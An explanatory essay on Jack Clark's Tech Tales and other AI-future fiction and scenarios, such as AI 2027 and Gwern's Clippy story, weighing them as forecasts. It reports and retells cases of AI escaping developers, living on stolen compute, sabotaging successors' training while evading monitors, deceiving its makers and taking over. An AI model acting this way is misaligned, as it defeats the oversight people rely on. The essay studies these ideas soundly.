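# Jack Clark's "Tech Tales" and the use of fiction to think about AI's future

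## What are the Tech Tales, and why does Jack Clark write them?

The Tech Tales are very short science-fiction stories by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He has been writing them since November 2016 and publishes them in *Import AI*, a weekly newsletter in which he summarises new AI research and explains why he thinks each item matters. An issue usually ends with a story. Most of the stories are set between a few years and a few decades in the future, and many start from a technology Clark has just been reading about.

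Clark comes from Brighton, England, and has a background in the humanities, according to the economist Tyler Cowen's introduction to *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. He started out as a technology journalist, covering distributed systems (software that runs across many computers at once) at The Register and neural networks at Bloomberg. He describes himself as the world's only reporter on each beat at the time. In 2016 he left journalism for OpenAI, where he became policy director, and a few years later he helped found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By May 2026 he was Anthropic's head of public benefit and led the new Anthropic Institute, according to an audience member's *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* (2026). The biography on the Import AI website gives the newsletter's readership as 70,000 a week and lists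 the science fiction and hiking among Clark's hobbies.

Clark writes forecasts, scenarios and speculative fiction about the future, sometimes in the same issue, and they are easy to confuse. A forecast is a statement about the future that somebody can later check, usually with a date and a probability. In *Import AI 478*, Clark (2026) said he expects that by the end of 2027 AI systems will have all but solved ProgramBench, a test in which they must rebuild a piece of software from the finished program and its documentation. A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, not necessarily a likely one. *AI 2027* is a well-known example, and Clark sometimes sketches small ones. In issue 480, while discussing a Meta glove that records hand movements, he pictured a runaway AI on stolen computers paying people to wear such gloves and do physical jobs for it, then added that he was not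 endorsing this future. Speculative fiction is invented stories set in a world that differs from ours in some way, often a future one, and its writer doesn't have to vouch for any of it. The Tech Tales are speculative fiction, although some have so little plot and so much explanation that they are close to scenarios.

### From "Crazy&Weird" to Tech Tales

The first story appeared in issue 17 of *Import AI*, where Clark explained that he had wondered whether readers would like something "crazy&weird" in the newsletter, and that they had voted yes. The story describes a factory in China in 2025 that runs in the dark. Software agents test changes to the production line in simulation and install the ones that work. When they can't diagnose a fault, they send pictures of it to an online marketplace where human engineers come up with a fix. One line invents new products, flies samples by drone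 to a focus group, and grows if the products sell. The story has no characters and is closer to a system diagram written out as prose. Its one idea is that a factory could evolve its own products.

For the next few weeks the stories in Clark's *Import AI* ran under the heading "Crazy&Weird". The story in issue 18 was about a house whose walls change colour to match its owner's clothes. A reader named Jack Galler wrote the story in issue 19, in December 2016, about a phone that composes a new song to fit each mood. The heading became "Tech Micro Tales" in issue 21 and "Tech Tales" in issue 22.

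Clark has kept up the habit for ten years. Nine of the ten issues from 473 to 482, which run up to November 2026, carry a story. The exception is issue 477, which Clark devoted to the text of a speech.

The form of the stories has changed more than their frequency. Nearly every story opens with a place, a date or both in square brackets. In the early ones, a scene of a few hundred words follows, showing someone in the middle of a task, such as a developer searching at two in the morning for the bug that made a company's inventory system order huge quantities of butter. The recent stories are more often fictional documents. Issue 482 has a memoir from 2033, issue 474 a record from a captured military site, and issue 479 a description of a children's game from the 2040s. A document written after the events lets Clark explain a whole society in a page, but it makes the story somewhat less dramatic.

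All nine recent stories also end with a note headed "Things that inspired this story", which the early ones lack. The notes mix technology, books and private life. For the story about the children's game, Clark lists SimCity and novels by Iain M. Banks and Hermann Hesse. For the one about the captured site, he lists the opening of a Vernor Vinge novel and the principle that anyone with access to the hardware can take over a system. The notes help a sceptical reader separate what Clark took from the world from what he made up.

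Two pieces of background recur in the stories. The Uplift is a period of upheaval in which AI transforms science and daily life. Five of the nine stories mention it, and the dates they give for it roughly agree. It is under way around 2029, continuing in 2034 and over by 2035. The Sentience Accords are a set of rules between humans and machines. They appear in three stories, and each time Clark adds a clause to suit the plot.

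### An embassy in Beijing, 2025

The story in issue 29, from February 2017, shows the method most plainly because the news item behind it appears earlier in the same issue. Clark reported that researchers at the University of Michigan and a spin-out company, CubeWorks, had built a neural network processor that measured 7.1 square millimetres and drew 288 microwatts. The researchers had in mind uses such as a home security camera that starts recording when a person or an animal moves but ignores a swaying branch. Clark joked about a futuristic beach that you come home from with processors in your shoes.

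In the story, drones fly over an embassy before dawn and drop thousands of chips, which people call "State Dust", onto the roof. The staff clean them up with vacuum cleaners and tiny mops, but more fall. Each chip turns on its microphone when it picks up certain phrases, then lies still until a government drone passes over with an encrypted signal and collects the data. Chips that get indoors leave again in badly handled rubbish or by hooking a plastic barb onto someone's trouser leg.

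These chips work like the researchers' camera: a detector that uses very little power stays awake so that the rest of the device can sleep until there is something worth recording. Clark changed the owner from a householder to a state and multiplied the number of devices by thousands. He then had to work out things the news item has no reason to cover, such as how to get data out of a secure building and how the people inside would react. They mop for a while, tighten security, and then resign themselves to it, which is probably the most believable thing in the story. He also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the chips ever existing: the data from one chip is nearly worthless, but a machine can piece together fragments from a whole city, so a sensor's weakness is no comfort if there are enough of them.

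The hardware is less plausible. The 288 microwatts power only the processor. An ordinary coin battery could run it for about three months, but the battery would have about forty times the chip's area, and the device would still need a microphone and a radio. Clark writes only that the chips use almost no power.

No public report describes anyone scattering listening dust over an embassy in 2025. The worry about piecing together fragments has held up better, though the fragments now come mostly from phones that people buy and carry themselves. Nearly all the stories from that winter were further off about the kind of AI, because Clark filled them with many narrow systems, each good at one thing. In issue 21, the software that runs Beijing in 2022 tracks every vehicle in the city but can't interpret a riddle in emojis. By 2025 the leading systems were general-purpose language models, for which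 emoji riddles are easy. Clark also missed this change in nonfiction predictions, and in issue 16 called it unlikely, in the short or medium term, that AI would write articles and screenplays indistinguishable from human ones.

One story from that winter came much closer. In issue 28, the narrator hunts spambots in 2023 that learn from their conversations, argue with strangers for months, win their trust and then send them links. Language models made something similar possible. But counting this story as a successful prediction while ignoring the dust story would be a mistake, because Clark gave neither a probability, and a reader in 2017 could not tell which he took more seriously or whether he was predicting anything.

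### "As I Lay Dreaming" and the Oxford lecture

Nine years later the stories had become more ambitious. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) introduced "As I Lay Dreaming" as an attempt to think through what a positive singularity might look like. He uses "singularity" to mean a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them.

A father tells his small son that doctors know how to put the boy's dying sister to sleep but not how to wake her. The father drives her to a place called the Life Center, says goodbye and leaves without looking back. The family gets on with life and the parents grow older. Meanwhile, the Uplift begins, and machines learn to wake mice from the same sleep, then monkeys and pigs, then people. One morning, one of the "overminds" sends the parents a treatment plan and asks for their consent. The girl wakes up healthy, laughs, and tells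 them how old they look.

The same issue opens with a lecture that Clark had given at the University of Oxford on 20 May 2026. It was the second Cosmos Lecture, which the Cosmos Institute put on with the university's Human-Centered AI Lab. His theme was that people can either explore the future that AI progress implies or "retreat from the present" by dismissing the technology. Towards the end he extended a graph of AI progress forward and made dated predictions about the world:

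- November 2026: AI is good enough at biology to matter a great deal both for science and for the risk of bioweapons.
- April 2027: people working with an AI system find something that later earns a Nobel Prize.
- November 2027: autonomous companies earn tens of millions of dollars.
- April 2028: two-legged robots start doing useful work alongside human tradespeople.
- December 2028: AI systems can design their own successors without help.

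He also made predictions about himself, including that by November 2027 he will spend more time reading science fiction an AI has written for him than regular science fiction.

In the lecture, Clark commits to dates, and people can hold him to them. He gives no probabilities, though, and some of the wording is vague. The date for the first prediction has already arrived, and it is hard to say what would have proved it wrong. The last prediction is much more specific, and he has since changed its date. In *Import AI 476*, Clark (2026) wrote that he now thought AI systems would more likely be able to improve themselves fully in 2027, where he had earlier expected 2028. He can update a forecast this way when new evidence arrives, which he can't do with a story.

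In "As I Lay Dreaming" he commits to very little of this kind. The story gives no dates, the Uplift happens without anyone in the story deciding on it, and Clark leaves open who controls the overminds, if anyone does. In the lecture he had warned that one can construct plausible scenarios in which AI kills everybody, and had said that an orderly slowdown would probably be good if the world could coordinate one. The story mentions such troubles only in passing. No wars reached the family's part of the world, and they got through the financial upheavals without going hungry. So even his good outcome seems to include wars, which this family was lucky to escape because of where it lived.

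Clark does commit to a view of what the technology is for, and to one causal claim, that AI could speed up medicine enough to save people who are beyond help today. He made the same claim in October 2026, in a speech to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but added that a flood of newly proposed drugs does little good if only a handful can ever be tested. The story passes over that difficulty, covering the testing in about a line. In the closing note, Clark says the feeling behind the story came from putting his children to bed and having visions of them while travelling. The story expresses a father's wish about the future, so it would be odd to judge it as a forecast.

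### A rule from the Sentience Accords

In the stories that refer to the Sentience Accords, by contrast, Clark typically assumes a rule and explores what living under it would be like. In issue 482, machines may not use anything new they have designed until humans can fully explain it. At first this only takes time, but then the machines start building on their earlier inventions and the explainers fall behind. To catch up, people and machines together construct enormous buildings that teach through physical experience. The narrator has walked six miles of corridor that imitate the path of plasma through a fusion reactor, with wind in place of the magnets. Inside the largest building yet, the narrator begins to suspect that the lessons are training humans to think like the machines they are supposed to be checking.

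This is quite good as a thought about policy. Clark finds two ways that an apparent safeguard, requiring humans to understand everything, could go wrong: understanding takes more and more effort, and that effort changes the people who make it. In his closing note, he traces the idea to the AI-written mathematics papers of 2026, which people may spend tens or hundreds of times longer understanding than the machines spent producing.

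The theme also connects Clark's fiction to his public work. Issue 473 has a story about scholars who try to connect machine discoveries back to human science. A few weeks later, in the IMF speech, he asked the audience how much of what AI discovers people need to understand, and called it a choice they would have to make. Issue 482 followed in November. One can't tell from the order whether the story shaped the speech or he had the subject on his mind all autumn.

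### Clark's reasons

Clark began writing the stories because readers wanted something odd at the end of the newsletter. He has since given more serious reasons. In the Oxford lecture, he described the stories as the place "where I wrestle with the implications of the technologies I'm learning about". The newsletter's summaries cover what a paper found and its notes cover why it might matter. In a story, he can show the technology in somebody's home.

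Clark has also made a general case for fiction. In October 2026, after a public conversation in San Francisco with the novelist Robin Sloan, he wrote that "technologists criminally underrate the value of the arts" as a way to think carefully about what technology does to the world. His example came from Sloan. AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, that year, and Sloan suggested reading the long record of their talk with themselves and one another as a play. A week later, Clark told an IMF audience of bankers and policymakers that taking AI seriously means giving ourselves "license to imagine a fundamentally different world".

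The stories also reflect how Clark reads research papers. In the item about Meta's glove, he wrote that he finds it helpful to ask how an AI would use a paper, much as one might ask what an intelligence agency would do with it. If you ask what an intelligence agency would do with a paper about a small chip, you get the embassy story.

All of this is Clark's own account of what the stories do for him. It is good evidence of why he writes them, but he offers no test of whether they make him better at judging the future.

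He does not write every word himself. In the Oxford lecture he said that he used AI in February 2025 to come up with codenames for AI projects in his fiction, and in May 2026 to write an AI character's speech. He also said that machines could obviously now do the whole newsletter. He carries on because writing keeps his interests and taste up to date, and he can then give those to an AI system as a starting point. This fits what he told Cowen a year earlier in Conversations with Tyler, that people will go on wanting "a kernel of humanity" in what they read, even when its makers use AI to produce it.

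### Narrator and agent

Clark acknowledges that he helps run one of the companies whose products he writes about. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) introduced the IMF speech by calling himself a narrator of what is happening in AI, an agent behind it, and a translator between communities. He added that he was trying to be clear about his "own culpability".

The double role gives him material. In the Oxford lecture he described returning to Anthropic in late February 2026, after some months of paternity leave, to find that some colleagues had stopped writing code and instead set Claude to work and checked the results. Clark called the people who do this a "verification layer" on top of a much larger organisation of machines. Two of his stories that autumn are about such layers. One is the tale of the explainers and their buildings. In the other, from issue 480, a machine gives therapy to humans,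 a second machine supervises the therapists, and thousands of people make a profession of studying the supervisor's mind. Most novelists would have to guess what such work is like, but Clark had colleagues who were already doing an early version of it.

The bias is easier to see across the run than in any single story. Very capable AI arrives in all nine recent tales. Progress never fizzles out and governments never halt it, although issue 473 has a long and sympathetic item on research into slowing AI down. The stories are hardly advertisements. One ends with a sealed-off AI system that an intruder lulls to sleep and turns into something else, and another with digital copies of people wondering whether they are in hell. But the hopeful and frightening stories share the premise that AI will be enormously powerful, and Anthropic's business rests on it too. This doesn't require Clark to be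 insincere, since somebody who doubted the premise would probably not have co-founded the company. Events so far have fit the premise, and when Clark has misjudged the pace of AI he has tended, by his own account, to guess too low.

Clark also shows a subtler slant in his choice of lovable characters. The hero of the story in issue 481 is Digital Cornbread, a conscious AI agent that has escaped its developers and lives on stolen computing power. It spends half its money on an American small town, where it gets a pothole filled and pays for a shopkeeper's broken window. Earlier in the same issue, Clark reports on experiments in which Scale AI researchers told AI models to secretly sabotage the training of their successors. The models planted the sabotage in 36% of 374 attempts, and the monitoring systems missed a fair number of the successful attacks. In this write-up, which he assumes AI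 systems will read too, Clark calls for more spending on oversight. So he doesn't hide the danger, but an endearing runaway is a convenient character for an AI developer to invent, and a reader who skips to the story at the end of the issue will miss the report on sabotage.

The Tech Tales occasionally blur reporting and invention. The story in issue 473 is written as an interview from 2032, in which a scholar of machine science looks back on the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026. The scholar cites the reactions of two real mathematicians, Cédric Villani and Terence Tao, and then goes straight on to describe events that have not happened. Readers who follow the news can tell where the invention begins, but others may not be able to.

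This matters more for Clark than for most science fiction writers because his stories appear directly below his write-ups of other people's papers in the same newsletter. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on an interview with Clark in *Politico*, wrote that he tends to ignore such hyped statements about the future, especially from AI labs that are raising money and trying to influence US policy. He made a partial exception for Clark because of the newsletter, where Clark had earned that trust by reading papers carefully for years.

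## How do other writers use stories to think about AI's future?

Several other people who work on AI also write stories about its future. Some include dates and numbers so that readers can check their predictions. Others write fiction, as Clark does, and leave readers to decide how seriously to take it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best known of those who give dates. He published one long scenario in August 2021 and another, with co-authors, in April 2025. The first ends in 2026, so readers can now compare nearly all of it with what happened.

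### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) pointed out that most authors write their stories backwards. They start with an idea of the ending and arrange events to get there, whereas reality runs from past to future. So he wrote forwards, starting with his best guess for 2022. He took that guess as given, asked what would most plausibly follow in 2023, and continued this way to 2026.

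In early 2026 he went through the results with the magazine editor Clara Collier, in her *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). His best prediction was probably about how people would use language models. More than a year before ChatGPT came out, he wrote that by 2025 making models bigger would no longer be exciting. Developers would instead make them run for longer before answering, in what he called "bureaucracies", where several models call on one another and review each other's work. This is a fair description of today's reasoning models and teams of agents.

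He also foresaw that the United States would restrict China's access to AI chips, though he expected this in 2024 and it happened in 2022. He correctly predicted that agents would arrive in 2025, but he expected developers to produce them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Developers instead trained them on maths, coding and web research.

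Kokotajlo was most clearly wrong about propaganda. He expected AI to make persuasion and censorship so effective that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives would use separate technology, and a religious coalition would even have its own internet. People did sort themselves somewhat between social networks, but not because of AI. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically got this wrong, but added that outsiders can't measure how much bots affect political debate.

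In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded 35 claims from the story's 2022 to 2024 chapters and marked 19 correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. Five of the seven wrong claims come from the 2024 chapter, the last of the three, as one would expect when each year builds on the one before.

This is an impressive record for 2021, but it is less clear how much the storytelling contributed to it. In an online discussion, Thane (2025) asked whether the best-informed people of the time would have found the predictions rather ordinary. If so, Kokotajlo's success owes more to his good understanding of the technology, which he could also have expressed as a list of forecasts.

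Kokotajlo defends writing stories on the grounds that it changes what he believes. Sometimes he writes out a possibility he had dismissed and finds that each step makes sense. Other times he finds that the story is incoherent and, as he told Collier, "You can't fix the plot holes." Writing stories also led him to ask what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings and how companies would respond, a question he says nobody was asking in 2021. He guessed that companies would first train chatbots to deny having feelings and later allow more interesting answers, which is roughly what some companies did.

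### AI 2027

Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, where he wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more engaging. The team used the same method on a larger scale, writing the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarding it and starting again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems and decide what each would do next. They also published separate research papers to support the story's assumptions about matters such as timing and the goals that AI systems might develop.

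The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI agents mainly to speed up its own AI research. In mid-2026 China begins to nationalise its AI research and plans to steal OpenBrain's model. The agents get so good at research that during 2027 they go from doing most of an engineer's job to beating humans at everything. Then OpenBrain finds signs that its latest model is deceiving it. In the "race" ending the company carries on regardless, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending it goes back to a model whose reasoning people can read, and a small group of people ends up controlling extremely powerful AI.

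The team says it wrote the first ending, the race, without trying to reach any particular outcome. It then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, which took several attempts. By Kokotajlo's own 2021 argument, the slowdown is the weaker forecast, because the team had decided beforehand that it would end well.

The date in the title has confused many readers. When the scenario came out, the team thought AI was more likely to reach human level across the board in 2027 than in any other year, but its median forecasts were later because it thought the later years combined were more likely still. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, so faster than the team expected. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague account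 is more likely to be true, but he thinks it is worth working through a specific one even if that version is unlikely.

Clark reviewed the scenario in *Import AI* and was struck by how little governments do in it. They help companies build infrastructure, add some security and eventually negotiate treaties, but they have almost no part in inventing the technology. To him, it was as though somebody had asked a simulator for "the most dangerous and least governed way to build species-transcending technology". His description fits the American half of the story better than the Chinese half, where the state takes over the industry. Clark said that the small role of governments made sense, which was what worried him. His own stories include the Sentience Accords, which at least imply that there were negotiations.

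### The quarrel over the timeline model

The most detailed criticism focuses on the model the team used to support its date. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's programming far faster and more cheaply than its human staff.

One version of the model starts from the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% success, a measure devised by METR, a research group that tests AI capabilities. The team put this length at 15 minutes in early 2025, doubling every four and a half months. It gave about 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

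The problem with this curve is that infinitely many doublings take a finite time. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on, for a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. So on this curve, AI will be able to do tasks of any length within four years, however short the tasks it can do today. When a Reddit user changed the published simulation's starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for superhuman coders was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved out to 2035.

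titotal also complained that the team gave little evidence for this shape of curve and had allowed for no uncertainty in the 10%. To show how much freedom a modeller has, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the same data. They put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They withdrew one of their arguments for the accelerating curve and admitted that a graph they had shared did not match their model. But they rejected most of the criticisms in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They argued that nobody has data on some of the most important factors, such as how fast research goes once AI does much of it, so any model that includes them must rely partly on judgement. Lifland's revised version had median forecasts of 2029 and 2030 for the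 arrival of superhuman coders, and still gave roughly a 25 to 40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027.

titotal was right that the model is weak evidence for 2027. Lifland himself conceded that he had probably fitted the parameters to his existing beliefs to some extent. That doesn't make 2027 unlikely, though, and titotal declined to offer a rival forecast. The model is best read as a check that the team's hunch didn't contradict the known trends, and a reader who was impressed by the simulations in particular should have been less so.

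### How the scenario has done so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in.

The average combines some very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the team had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Counting every prediction equally would give a mean of 75%, but almost half of the predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged by category instead, which gave a lower score.

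The error in the team's graph also affects how accurate their forecast looks. METR's measure of task length has grown at 0.66 times the pace shown on the faulty graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reaches superhuman coders in early 2027. A critic who used the published graph would therefore have called the forecast much too fast, when on this measure it was about right.

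The team became more cautious about its timelines over 2025, and by February 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding was 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that forecast earlier, to mid-2028. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

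The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, Clark's company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of their scenario, whose story is driven by this speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

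The new date depends heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecasts should get shorter but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that evidence of AI speeding up AI research doesn't show that the resulting systems will soon be better than experts at everything else, because progress elsewhere may depend on data that someone first has to collect.

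The hardest predictions in *AI 2027* have yet to be tested. The team said that its account up to the end of 2026 mostly extended existing trends, and that its uncertainty grew a great deal after that. It thought the events it set in 2027 could plausibly go five times faster or slower. A good score for 2025 and 2026 is a reason to take the rest of the scenario seriously, but it is weak evidence of whether the machines would deceive their makers or what governments would do about it.

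### Short fiction from inside the field

Richard Ngo, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, has collected his short stories in *The Gentle Romance* (2025). He writes them because fiction forces a writer to be concrete, which is similar to one of Kokotajlo's reasons. An essayist can write that people may gradually merge with their AI assistants without giving details, but in the title story Ngo has to show one man doing it and decide what he gains and gives up.

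Ngo's concrete details, though, are about what a life would be like, while Kokotajlo's are about dates and dollars. Not all of Ngo's stories are set in the future. In "The King and the Golem" (2023), a king who has everything except someone he can trust acquires a golem and tries to find out whether he can trust it. AI developers have the same problem, since a treacherous servant, like a loyal one, would behave well while its master was watching. No event could prove this story right or wrong, but a reader can still ask whether its reasoning holds up and whether a golem is enough like an AI system for that reasoning to apply.

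Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, took a more technical approach in "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022). An automated search for better AI designs at a fictional company, MoogleBook, produces a model that learns unusually well. Its training text includes discussions of dangerous AI, such as the thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole world into paperclips. While looking for ways to earn more reward, the model considers whether it might be such a machine, and finds that acting like one would increase its reward. It names itself Clippy, after the paperclip assistant in old versions of Microsoft Office, escapes and takes over the world. Researchers have since begun to test whether training on text about harmful AI makes real models behave worse.

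Gwern wrote a story to imagine how a sudden AI takeover could happen with only known kinds of neural network and the known effects of making them larger. Unusually for fiction, the story links to research papers throughout, so a sceptical reader can check whether anyone has built something like each step of the plot.

But the papers support only the separate steps. If a story has twenty steps, and each is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 12% chance of happening. Readers easily overlook this, an error related to the conjunction fallacy, and a good link at every step probably makes them more likely to do so. Gwern never claimed that events would go exactly this way. The story is a good answer to someone who can't picture any route from today's technology to disaster, but it doesn't help much in judging how likely that disaster is.

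### Stories with an expert's reply

In the series Future Tense Fiction, one person imagines a future and another assesses it. The editors commission a short story from a fiction writer, then ask someone who works on the subject to write an essay in response, and publish the two together. The series began in the online magazine *Slate*, through a partnership with Arizona State University and the think tank New America. It now appears in *Issues in Science and Technology*, which the university publishes with the US National Academies.

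An early example is Paolo Bacigalupi's "Mika Model" (2016), in which a companion robot that has killed its owner goes to a police station and asks for a lawyer. Ryan Calo, a law professor who specialises in robotics, wrote the reply, which discusses whether the killing would count as murder or product liability.

Calo took the robot as given and asked how the law would apply to it. This division of labour is useful because the novelist doesn't have to be an expert on liability and the lawyer doesn't have to invent a plot. It is less useful to a reader who wants to know whether such a robot is likely. An expert who accepts a story's premise to discuss its consequences may even make the premise seem more plausible than it is.

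### Where the Tech Tales fit

| Work | How the writer proceeds | What the writer claims | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's scenarios | Forwards from the present, one period at a time | A possible course of events, near the writer's best guess | Dates and numbers, as they fall due |
| Gwern's story | Builds a plot out of published research | The steps are technically conceivable | The linked papers |
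| Ngo's stories | Works out one life or one fable in detail | Nothing about likelihood | Whether the reasoning holds up |
| Future Tense Fiction | A commissioned story, then an expert's essay | The premise is worth discussing | The essay's arguments |
| Tech Tales | Often starts from research Clark has just read | Usually nothing about likelihood | The research behind the story, when Clark names it |

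The Tech Tales are closest to Gwern's story, because both draw on real papers. But Gwern researched one long chain of events in great detail, while Clark usually spends a page on a single development. Because his stories are short and he has to write another for the next issue, he can try out ideas that he wouldn't want to defend at the length of a scenario, and drop a bad one without explanation. Future Tense Fiction's editors invite an outsider to respond to a story, whereas Clark writes the notes under a Tech Tale himself.

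Clark's stories carry no probabilities, so he never has to account for a wrong guess in one. Kokotajlo's team had to explain publicly why it had given a less than 4% chance to something that METR's figures imply has now happened. Forecasters who can be shown wrong in this way are a better guide to when a technology will arrive. The Tech Tales are useful instead because Clark has written so many that they form a ten-year record of what seemed strange or worrying to someone in the field before anyone knew how it would turn out.

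## Does a vivid story make people's judgement of the future better or worse?

Kokotajlo says that writing stories changes his beliefs about the future, and Clark says he uses his stories to work through the implications of new technology. Neither has shown that writing stories makes his beliefs more accurate. Psychologists have studied the question for decades, though mostly with stories about politics, health and crime. Their experiments suggest that imagining a future in detail helps people notice possibilities they would have missed, but also tends to make those possibilities seem more likely than they are.

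### Treating a story as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, found that more than half the time he tried to introduce the subject, people responded first by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He called this generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating events in a story as if they were observations about the world. The wiki entry *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003. He made the full argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007).

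Yudkowsky first points out that writers choose events to make a plot people will enjoy, which favours some futures over others. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an ending may be much more probable than one in which heroes defeat an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

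Yudkowsky thinks a reader can't correct for this just by discounting the heroics, because a story contains no probabilities. A forecaster can spread the odds over several outcomes or admit to not knowing, while a novelist has to pick one. He illustrates this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a shimmering black discus with 45%.

People then remember all these choices under one short name. Asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* means asking about dozens of details at once, and nobody had evidence for choosing them over the huge number of alternatives. In Yudkowsky's view, most of the work in a question like this is narrowing the possibilities to a few that deserve attention, and starting from a film skips that step.

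The last part of the argument is that people remember events from films and cite them as if they had happened in another country, even though hardly anyone believes the films. Yudkowsky notes that viewers didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, when the *Terminator* war was due. Yet they will answer a point about AI by asking whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction this way too. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that brain implants wouldn't make people much more intelligent, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware.

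Yudkowsky offers anecdotes and no experiment, but the habit is easy to recognise. The blogger ADH gives a newer example of how fiction can mislead in *Justice for Dr. Pulaski* (2026). In a typical older novel about the arrival of AI, conservatives would distrust the machines and progressives would sympathise with them. ADH thinks the reverse is closer to the truth in America in 2026. This is one writer's impression, but if it is right, someone who had planned a political campaign around those novels would have sought the wrong allies.

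People can still learn from fiction. In one of Clark's stories, machines may not use their inventions until humans can explain them, and the explainers fall behind. A reader can reasonably argue that explaining gets harder when machines keep building on their own earlier inventions, because that reasoning would be just as good in an essay. But the rule's failure in the story is not evidence that such a rule would fail in reality.

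### Why detail makes a story convincing

Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone, because whenever both happen, each one happens. People who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested for it among 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul.

In Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), one group of forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. The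 effect was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, with estimates of 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may have reminded people of a way relations could collapse that readers of the shorter version hadn't thought of. If so, 0.14% was the worse estimate, and the story improved people's judgement. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong.

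In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman did show the same people both versions. They asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, yet 58% chose it. When the researchers changed the question so that the heart attack and the age belonged to different men, the share fell to 29%. The error was much more common when one detail seemed to help explain the other, as the details in a good plot do. So adding a believable cause can make a story more convincing even though it makes the story less probable.

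To find the probability of a long chain of events, like the one in Gwern's story, we multiply the probabilities of its steps. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

The words "once the earlier ones have happened" matter because one event can make the next likelier. Say there is a 50% chance that an AI system carries out a major cyberattack, and the chance that the government then takes over the company that made it is 80% if there is an attack and 10% if there isn't. The chance of an attack followed by a takeover is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The overall chance of a takeover, with or without an attack, is 45%. Someone who multiplied 50% by 45% instead of 80% would get about 23% for the story, which is much too low.

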